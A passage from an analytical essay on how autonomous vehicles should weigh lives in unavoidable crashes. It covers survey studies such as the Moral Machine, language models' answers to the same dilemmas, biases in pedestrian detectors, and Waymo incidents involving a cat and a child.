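A visitor to the Moral Machine who thought a car should ignore age had no way to say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this affected the results. They analysed answers from 2,352 people drawn from samples roughly representative of the US and British populations. About half had to say, for example, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

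One group had to choose whom the car should save, and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. A second group could also choose equal treatment, and most did. In the first group, 87.7% wanted the car to save women, but 97.9% of the second group wanted it to treat men and women equally. About 80% of the second group wanted it to treat children and the elderly equally. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

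"Treat equally" is a vague instruction for a car about to hit either a child or a pensioner, because one of them will still be hurt. Bigman and Gray suggest that a car can treat people equally by ignoring age, sex and social class, or by not detecting them. The car would then choose based on other facts, such as how many people are on each path.

In a further test of this idea, 993 Americans read descriptions of two cars and said which one should be allowed on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on facts of the situation, such as the number of people. The second car's decisions also depended on people's age, sex and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car.

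That figure is strong evidence against a car that uses all these features, but weaker evidence against one that uses only age. Participants had to accept or reject the features together, so some of the 89.9% may have wanted cars to favour children but rejected the second car because it also used status or sex.

### The reply and the sliders

Replying to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that the method can affect the answers but argued that the wording had favoured equality. The first two options contained the word "kill", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have been worded to have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

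Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this objection. In a study with 843 Americans, their third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions when the wording changed. The wording clearly matters, but equality kept a large majority on many questions even with a fall of that size.

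The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making their 13 choices, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle position meant valuing them equally. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, valuing both sides equally was not the most common choice for species, number, age or obeying the law. The table compares the three methods.

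| Factor | Moral Machine choices | Commonest slider position | Commonest answer in Bigman and Gray's first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Strongly for humans | For humans | Not asked |
| Number | Strongly for more lives | For more lives | Save more |
| Age | Strongly for the young | For the young | Equal |
| Obeying the law | For the lawful | For the lawful | Equal |
| Social status | For high status | Equal | Equal |
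| Fitness | Weakly for the fit | Equal | Equal |
| Sex | Weakly for women | Equal | Equal |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Weakly for pedestrians | Equal | Equal |
| Swerving or staying on course | Weakly for staying | Equal | Equal |

The sliders also have a problem, because each one started at an estimate of what the user's earlier choices implied rather than in the middle. A user who had just spared several children would find the age slider already set towards the baby, and people often stay close to a starting value. The researchers got a similar picture when they repeated the analysis with only the users who had moved the slider in question, but the starting position could still have influenced how far those users moved it. However, users did return the status slider to equality even though their choices had favoured the rich, so a biased starting point evidently did not stop them from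 correcting a preference they disliked.

All three methods support counting people and give little support to ranking them by sex, fitness or status, but their results differ on age. The reply offers two possible explanations. People may feel differently about a general policy than about a drawing of a girl next to an old man, or many may have no settled view and form one as they answer. Age weights in road-safety surveys also depended on the question.

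Bigman and Gray did not ask about animals, so their results are not evidence against the preference for humans over pets, which was among the strongest in the Moral Machine.

### Drawings, text and virtual cars

Looking at a drawing on a website may also be too different from real driving. For *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) adapted the virtual-reality set-up of the experiment with dogs and goats. Their car travelled at 36 km/h and had only human figures in its path. They analysed the choices of 189 participants, whose average age was 24.

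Almost everyone spared the larger group. When one adult stood in one lane and two or six in the other, seven of the 189 participants drove into the larger group. When the other lane held four adults, twelve did. Participants also spared children over adults and adults over an old man. To test whether height explained the preference for children, the researchers added a kneeling adult as tall as the child. Participants still spared the child more often.

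In another part of the experiment, one adult stood on the pavement and two to seven stood in the road. Most participants drove onto the pavement to spare the larger group, and did so more consistently when it had at least three people. Their choice conflicts with the proposal to protect people not involved in the crash, and with the German ethics commission's rule against sacrificing them. Respondents in the Swedish survey on swerving were much more reluctant to hit someone on a crossing.

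The last part tested self-sacrifice by having participants choose between hitting a group of two to seven adults and driving off a cliff. About half chose the cliff for every group size, and most chose it when the group had at least five people. Participants were more willing to sacrifice themselves than most people's answers about which car they would buy suggest, but they were in no real danger. Some said afterwards that they hit the group expecting only injuries, because the car seemed too slow to kill anyone.

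The researchers excluded 15 participants who withdrew because of nausea or objections to the set-up. A person who refuses to choose a victim is expressing a view about crash-decision rules, and the results omit that view.

In Sütfeld and colleagues' 2019 comparison of virtual reality with text, participants spared children in about 90% of choices, women in about 60% and the elderly in about 10%. The one clear effect of format was that participants protected elderly people more when they saw them than when they read the word "elderly". The written label may make age stand out, or the figures may not have looked old enough. Time limits of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened the preferences about age.

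Given these results, the website's simple drawings seem less of a problem than one might expect. The results do not answer the objection about equality, because every version made participants choose between two victims and none let them say that age should not count.

The more recent *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) examined people's reasons instead of their choice of victims. Researchers at Utrecht University and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, recruited 204 students. One group looked at black-and-white drawings of traffic situations and the other watched 3D animations. Both groups rated the relevance of ten considerations from 1 to 5.

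| Consideration | Drawings | Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm, when harm was likely | 4.54 | 4.63 |
| Pedestrian's moral responsibility, when harm was likely | 3.12 | 3.55 |
| "Fair innings", when harm was likely | 3.11 | 3.01 |
| Physical harm, when harm was unlikely | 3.58 | 3.77 |
| Damage to the car, when harm was unlikely | 3.81 | 3.11 |

Gros and colleagues conclude that animations make people more utilitarian. The lower rating for damage to the car fits that conclusion, but the higher rating for a pedestrian's responsibility doesn't clearly fit, because blaming someone for an accident is different from minimising harm. The researchers also tested the two groups about a year apart, so part of the difference may come from the participants rather than the graphics. Physical harm ranked first in both formats when harm was likely, and the fair-innings rating hardly changed, but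 weights based on such ratings would still depend partly on the graphics.

### A pet, a tourist and a hundred dogs

The Moral Machine showed anonymous pets. In *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013) asked 573 people to imagine that a bus was about to hit a pet and a person, and that they could save only one. They varied whose pet it was and how close the participant was to the person.

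Given a choice between a foreign tourist and a pet, 40.2% of participants would save the pet if it was their own, but only 12.6% would if it was someone else's. Only 2.3% would save their own pet over a grandparent, and 2% over a sibling. Women were more likely than men to choose their pet over strangers and distant relatives. The sample was far from representative, since some participants came from a social website for pet owners and 68% were women. The true share of people who would save their own pet over a tourist may well be lower than 40%.

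The gap between the 40.2% who would save their own pet over a tourist and the 12.6% who would save somebody else's matters more for cars than either figure. The tourist was the same and a pet was at risk both times, so the difference must come from the relationship with the animal. Among people who chose their own pet and gave a reason, 59.7% mentioned their emotional bond. A car has no such bond, so a rule for every car would have to treat each animal as somebody else's, which makes 12.6% the more relevant figure. Even the 40.2% would not justify a car that let tourists die to save its owner's dog, just as wanting to protect one's family does not justify a car that ignores pedestrians.

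Asking how many animals outweigh a person is a better test of the species score. Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, recruited 622 adults and children aged 5 to 9. They described two sinking boats, one carrying 1, 2, 10 or 100 people and the other carrying 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Participants could save one boat or say that they couldn't decide.

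Almost all the adults chose to save one person over even 100 dogs or pigs. But 71% of the children in the main study chose to save 100 dogs over one person, and a majority chose to save ten pigs. Many valued one dog as much as one person. In a smaller study, the researchers asked what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. Children again gave people less priority than adults did, so liking dogs doesn't fully explain the difference.

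Under Buchanan's score, with 20 points for a human, 11 dogs outweigh a person, so the score is closer to the children's answers than to the adults'. The version with 1,000 points for a human, where it takes 501 dogs to outweigh a person, would fit the adults' answers. But the study stopped at 100 dogs, so it doesn't show whether the adults think no number of dogs could outweigh a person.

In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested whether children give people less priority than adults do simply because they overlook the mental differences between people and animals. The 307 participants, children and adults in the United States and Spain, heard a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. All could feel pain and emotion equally. Children still gave people less priority than adults did, generally even when the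 person and the monkey were equally clever.

Adults, by contrast, often favour humans whatever an animal's abilities. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews experiments in which people gave humans more protection even when the animals had higher mental capacities. It attributes this to people giving humans a higher status simply for being human, which Peter Singer calls speciesism. In a Polish study, Paruzel-Czachura et al. (2024) found that both children and adults favoured humans more strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs. Chimpanzees' mental capacities are much closer to ours, so a ranking by capacities, such as Kagan's view would suggest, should put them above dogs.

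Wilks et al. think people probably learn the strong priority for humans from the society around them, but a learned view can still be right. Singer's claim that species alone doesn't justify different treatment is a moral claim, so a survey can't prove or refute it.

### Public acceptance and the prejudices of a majority

The practical argument for following public preferences is that safer cars save lives only if people use them. Awad and colleagues argue that any agreement among ethicists on how cars should decide would be useless if citizens disagreed with it and refused to use the cars. They also predict that policymakers who give children no special status will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. The surveys on self-sacrificing cars also gave reason to worry that people might not buy them.

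There is also a democratic reason to use public preferences. A crash-decision rule divides risk among people who have not individually agreed to it, and engineers and philosophers have no special right to choose that rule for everyone else. Asking the public is at least better than leaving the choice to a manufacturer.

Bigman and Gray answer with a thought experiment in which the Moral Machine makes people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The results might well reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want self-driving cars to act on it. Likewise, people may not want cars to act on the preferences the Moral Machine did find for sparing women, the fit and the rich.

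Awad and colleagues largely agree. They say that policymakers need not let cars favour women over men, athletes over overweight people or executives over homeless people, and they don't insist that cars favour children either. But if a regulator follows public opinion on the number of lives saved and ignores it on social status, the regulator needs a reason for the difference, which a survey of preferences can't provide.

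The slider results suggest a possible filter that keeps only the preferences people still endorse when they state them openly. This would remove preferences based on status, sex and fitness. It would keep those based on age, at least according to those results, although most of Bigman and Gray's participants would remove them too.

The filter is useful, but it can miss prejudices that people endorse openly. In the story about the magical snow, American adults clearly tended to save a very clever person over a less clever one, although they could have said that they couldn't decide. American children showed no such preference. A car that copied the adults would give less protection to people with intellectual disabilities. Caviola and colleagues were studying how people value animals and did not propose any such rule, but their result shows the kind of prejudice a designer might copy from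 a survey.

Public preferences seem a good basis for some weights and a poor basis for others. If most people care more about dogs than cats, giving dogs more weight wrongs no person. The preference for saving more people can also be defended independently, on the ground that people who didn't know their place in a crash would have reason to choose it. But if a weight raises the risk for people who know in advance that they are in the affected group, such as the old or the disabled, it needs a justification they could be expected to accept, and the fact that others outnumber them does not provide one.

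Regulators should take the predicted backlash seriously but needn't treat it as certain. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly, so a government that forbids age weights can cite some public support. None of these surveys measured how people react after a real crash, when a photograph of a dead child or grandmother might change many of the answers.

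### What language models choose

Researchers have also given written versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and had them choose whom the car should spare. In a 2025 study, bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models and found that the larger ones came closer to the public's overall preferences, according to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026).

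Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 versions of models, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Most of them judged 10,000 scenarios each, and versions that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto calculated the effect of each of the nine factors, as in the original survey, and then measured how far each model was from the human results:

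distance = √( sum over the nine factors of (model's effect − human effect)² )

Larger models were closer on average. Making a model ten times larger reduced the distance by about 21%, but size explained only about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length also came closer, especially the smaller ones.

A model's choices also depend on how a user sets it up. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told three older models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone young, religious or conservative. Political labels changed the answers most. GPT-4o normally favoured people of high status, as the human respondents did, but reversed that preference when told to answer as a progressive. Real conservatives and progressives differed much less in the original survey. A car's priorities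 should not depend on a description of its owner's politics.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer these dilemmas in early tests because of their built-in safety mechanisms. Takemoto's comparison can use only answers that pick one side, so it excludes refusals. The original survey similarly gave respondents no way to express a wish for equal treatment.

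A small distance does not show good moral judgement, because the measure penalises every departure from the survey, including those made for good reasons. Suppose a model matches the public on eight factors but ignores age, as German law requires when lives are in danger. Its effect for age is 0 and the public's is 0.49, so its distance is 0.49. A model that copied every human preference, including the one for the rich that users rejected on the sliders, would have a perfect distance of zero.

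A language model's agreement with the survey does not give the survey independent support either. Language models learn from human-written text, so they may reproduce the public's preferences. Takemoto could not establish whether the original scenarios were in the training data, though the models are unlikely to have memorised the thousands of new combinations in the test. The paper describes a close match with the survey as agreement with the average of mostly Western respondents, not with a universal moral standard.

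## Whether a car can know what the rules require

People and language models answering crash dilemmas on a screen are told who is on each path. A car has to work this out from its sensors, including whether a small figure is a child, sometimes in less than a second and in the dark. Some crash-decision rules require much more of this information than others.

### What each rule needs to know

Every rule that compares victims needs the number of individuals on each path, the chance of hitting each one and the likely injury. Beyond that, the rules differ:

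| Rule | What the car must also know about each individual |
|---|---|
| Equal-count, all animals | Whether it is a living creature or an object |
| Equal-count, humans only | Whether it is a person |
| People before animals, as in Germany | Whether it is a person, an animal or an object |
| Species score | Its species |
| Child-first | Whether it is a person under the age limit |
| Life-years | The person's age in years |

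A car that simply brakes in its lane only has to detect whether something is ahead. If it may also steer into empty space, it also has to verify that the space is empty.

### Finding the people

A pedestrian detector is software that draws a box around each person in a camera image. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight of them on 8,311 street photographs taken from vehicles. Two people labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult. A pedestrian counted as detected if the overlap between the detector's box and the correct one was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

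| Detectors and images | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Average, daytime | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Average, night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Detector that missed the fewest children | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Detector that missed the most children | 44.7% | 61.3% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20 percentage points, probably because a smaller body fills fewer pixels and gives the software less information. Even the detector that missed the fewest children missed them five times as often as it missed adults.

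Only 591 of the 20,115 people in the photographs were children, and about 70 of those children appeared at night, so the night figure for children is rough. The test also left out people who were very small in the picture or largely hidden, as a child is when first stepping out from behind a parked car.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* found in 2019 that detectors did clearly worse on children than on adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors, including newer ones. It compared people by pose and by how much of the body was hidden, so it doesn't show whether the gap between children and adults has narrowed.

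These are research programs that work on single photographs. A robotaxi captures each person in many successive images and has other sensors too. The newest Waymo cars carry 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses), according to *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026). These cars probably have much lower miss rates, but outsiders have little data to check this against. In November 2025 Missy Cummings, who heads the robotics centre at George Mason University, asked in the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2025) whether Waymo had trained its vision system adequately on cats, dogs and small children by day and night. She wanted the company to disclose more about what the training covers.

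A person the car fails to detect has a weight of zero under every rule. At the average miss rates in the table, a car would detect 56% of children and 76% of adults, so the equal-count rule would in effect protect a child about three-quarters as much as an adult. Raising a child's weight to 1.36 would equalize the average protection. But it would not protect a child the car hasn't detected, and the German ethics commission's rules forbid weighting by age.

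These errors affect some rules more than others. Suppose that in case 2, with one child on one path and four adults on the other, the car overlooks each person independently at the average rates. The equal-count rule still sends the car towards the child about 97% of the time, because the car would have to overlook at least three of the four adults for the result to change. The child-first rule fails 44% of the time, when the car overlooks the child and so detects no children on either path. People standing together in bad light tend to go unseen together, so the true figure for the equal-count rule would be lower than 97%.

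Overlooking the child also defeats a car that steers only into empty space, since the child's path looks empty.

### Telling a child from an adult

Once the car has found a person, the child-first rule requires it to judge whether that person is a child. The two people who labelled the photographs worked separately and agreed closely on who was a child, but they judged by appearance, and nobody can tell by looking whether a teenager has turned 18.

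Suppose that 10% of pedestrians are children. A classifier, which is software that sorts things into groups, recognises 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Among 1,000 pedestrians it works out like this:

1. There are 100 children and 900 adults.
2. The classifier flags 90 of the children and misses 10.
3. It also flags 45 of the adults.
4. So 135 people get a child's priority, and 45 of them, or one third, are adults.

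The result depends heavily on how many children are about, even though the classifier is equally good in every row:

| Children among pedestrians | Adults among the people flagged as children |
|---|---|
| 3%, as in the photographs | 64% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50%, as there might be outside a school | 5% |

If 10% of people are children, the share of adults wrongly flagged as children would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% before adults made up only one in twenty of the people flagged.

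In case 2, the classifier has to be right about all five people, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.95⁴, or about 73%, if its errors are independent. In the other 27% of cases, it mistakes the child for an adult, at least one adult for a child, or both. Under the child-first rule, a single mistake moves someone from no protection to complete priority, or the reverse.

A planner could weight each person by the probability that they are a child, instead of relying on a label. In the example with 10% children, a person flagged as a child has a two-thirds chance of being one, and an unflagged person has a chance of about 1.2%. If a child counts as two adults, the flagged person counts as 1.67 adults and the unflagged person as 1.01, which limits the effect of a mistake.

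Under the child-first rule, the same two people would count for 0.67 and 0.012. Adults would have a little protection, but only because the car might have mistaken a child for an adult. Fifty-eight people not flagged as children would outweigh one person who was, so the rule would no longer give strict priority to those the car identifies as children.

The life-years rule is harder to apply. In the earlier example with an eight-year-old on the other path, the car would spare the group of four if they were all 65 but hit them if they were all 70. A five-year error in judging their ages would therefore reverse the decision, and few people could guess a stranger's age that closely from a moving car.

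### Predicting the collision and the injury

The Munich planner's estimate of a pedestrian's injury depends mainly on the car's speed at impact, because a 1,500 kg car that hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian changes the pedestrian's speed by about 95% of the car's speed. The car has to predict its impact speed from its current speed, its distance from the pedestrian and its braking. A curve fitted to past crashes then gives the chance of a serious injury.

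Such a curve is often S-shaped. An illustrative one, with v as the impact speed in km/h, is

chance of serious injury = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − 50) / 11))

This gives a 50% chance at 50 km/h, and the chance falls towards zero at low speeds. A real curve would use values from crash records in place of 50 and 11.

Errors in the predicted impact speed cause errors in the injury estimate. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h might calculate its impact speed from an expected braking rate of 8 m/s² over the eight metres to a pedestrian.

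| What the car got wrong | Impact speed | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.0 km/h | 13% |
| Braking is only 7 m/s² | 32.4 km/h | 17% |
| The pedestrian is two metres closer | 35.4 km/h | 21% |

A two-metre error raises the risk by more than half. When a car chooses between two pedestrians with similar estimates, an error of that size can make it hit the one who will suffer more. The error is much less likely to change a choice between one person and four, because one path's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about four relative to the other's.

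Even a perfect curve of injury risk against speed gives only an average. Of 100 pedestrians hit at a speed with a 21% risk of serious injury, about 79 escape it, and the car can't predict which ones. Age accounts for some of the difference, so a planner that ignores age will make less accurate predictions.

The chance of hitting someone may be harder to estimate than the injury it would cause, because people and animals move. The forecasts that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested were often too confident about other road users' first movements. Scott Moura, a transport engineer at Berkeley, told Mission Local that a car must both detect an animal and predict how it will react to the car.

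### KitKat and the car's blind spot

KitKat was a cat who lived at Randa's Market, a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco. Late on 27 October 2025, a Waymo stopped outside to pick up passengers. As it pulled away, it ran over the back half of his body, and he died soon afterwards.

Waymo confirmed the collision three days later and said the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". The next morning, two witnesses told Mission Local (2025) that they had seen KitKat sit in front of the car for about seven seconds before he walked underneath it. Waymo did not release its own video.

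In December the shop's owner released surveillance footage that supported the witnesses' accounts. The New York Times published it first. According to Mission Local, KitKat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched beside the tyre and tried to get him out. She stepped back, and within seconds the car drove off.

Waymo then said it had left the woman out of its first statement so that she would not feel blamed. That reason does not explain why the company said the cat had darted.

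Cummings thought the car had almost certainly detected KitKat while he sat in front of it. But robotaxis have no sensors underneath, because dirt would soon disable them. Cummings also thought the cars lack object permanence, the understanding that something out of sight is still there. A human driver who saw a cat go under the car could remember it and check. Cummings didn't have the car's own data, but the 25 seconds in the footage fit this explanation better than a sudden dash.

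The same blind spot can hurt people. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, failed to detect a woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet.

The car that killed KitKat was standing still and could have waited, so it did not have to choose between him and anyone else. Buchanan's score gives a cat four points and an empty road none, so a planner using it would have kept the car still if it had data showing the cat was there. A higher score for cats would not have saved KitKat, because the planner apparently had no such data.

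### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it and behind a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

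Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. On the illustrative injury curve, the risk is about 8% at that speed, compared with 2 or 3% at the car's speed.

The comparison starts with the human driver in the same situation, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into a similar question on 28 January. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) says it will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby.

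Waymo's figures suggest that the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked just as hard from the same point. The crash happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 225 (15²) needed to stop a car travelling at 15 mph. The calculation assumes that the girl would have moved in the same way, so it can't settle whether the car was at fault.

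The investigation appears still open. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report dated 9 November 2026, mentioned it without giving an outcome. According to the NTSB's account, all aspects of the crash remain under investigation.

Neither Waymo nor the NTSB describes a second possible victim, so every rule that gives the girl any weight would have required the car to brake, as it did. Waymo says the car detected her once she was visible. But it had not slowed down enough beforehand to allow for the possibility that a child would run out from between parked or queuing cars. NHTSA is examining whether it should have.

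The crash was the second recorded contact between a Waymo and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The same report describes a Waymo in Arizona that stopped on a teenage passenger's foot in November 2025 and stayed there until rescuers lifted the car. Waymo said the teenager had opened the door and tried to get out while the car was still moving. That case did not involve a choice between victims either, but it shows that staying still after a collision is not always safest.

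### Tesla, Waymo and grey kittens

In October 2026, Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin closed at 11 p.m. each night. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which need light and contrast to pick out an animal. Lidar and radar don't, but Musk has called lidar "a fool's errand".

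Days later, Musk called Waymos "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, Fox Business, 2026). He claimed that Tesla had solved the problem but gave no date for the update and no data on how well it worked, according to the Daily Mail's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026).

The Daily Mail also gives figures from federal records. Waymo reported at least nine crashes with animals between July 2025 and July 2026, and said six involved domestic animals. One of its cars hit a small dog in San Francisco on 30 November 2025, and the family later had the dog put down. Tesla reported one animal crash in the same period, in a robotaxi with a human supervisor.

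These numbers can't show whose cars are safer for pets. Waymo has about 4,000 driverless cars that run around the clock, while Popa put Tesla's fleet in Austin at about 17 in August. A fair comparison would need the miles each fleet drove at night in places with loose animals. The counts may also be too low, because a car that doesn't detect a small animal may not detect the collision either.

Musk complains that the cars fail to detect animals. His complaint and the crash counts contain no example of a car hitting a pet to spare a person, or ranking a cat below a dog. Better night vision might have saved some of the animals, but probably not KitKat. Waymo's cars already carry sensors that work in the dark, but he went where none of them could detect him.

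### What better sensors would change

Sensors and software will very probably improve. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that companies can issue patches, so a fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". If the technology does improve, today's miss rates are a poor reason to reject a rule that cars will follow for decades.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a reason for some caution. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. It said it had finished installing the fix in November. But most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened after that, according to Claims Journal, and in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked. Riggs thinks Waymo was not entirely at fault in every case. The defect could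 make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then pass it anyway, so failing to see the bus can't be the whole explanation.

Even a car that perfectly detected everything in view would still have limits. It couldn't detect a child hidden behind an SUV or predict with certainty whether a dog beside the road would run left or right. It would have to treat these as probabilities, as the common formula does.

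The humans-only count is the rule closest to being usable now, because the car only has to detect people and count them. A rule that puts people before animals also requires the car to tell the two apart, which should usually be easier than judging someone's age. The objections to both rules are mostly moral, and better sensors would not settle them. Even with perfect detection, a designer would still have to decide whether a car may kill one person to save four, and whether it should kill a dog to spare a person a slight risk of a bruise.

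Reliable recognition of species would make Buchanan's score usable, but the numbers in it would still need a justification.

A car could apply the child-first rule to young children, but not to teenagers near the age limit, because it couldn't tell from their appearance whether they were under it. The rule would still face the objection that it ignores harm to adults.

To apply the life-years rule, a car would need people's ages, perhaps from a signal sent by their phones. The signal would remove much of the error, but everyone on the pavement would have to reveal their age to passing cars, and people without a phone would be at a disadvantage. More precise information would also make the rule more discriminatory. If a car had data on a pedestrian's heart disease, it could calculate their remaining years more accurately, but the rule would then favour hitting them over a healthy person.

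Bigman and Gray suggested that a car could treat people equally by not detecting age at all. But recognising children is useful well before a crash, because a child on the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road. Engineers could let the car use age to predict movement and choose a safe speed outside a school, but exclude age from the weights it applies once a crash is unavoidable.
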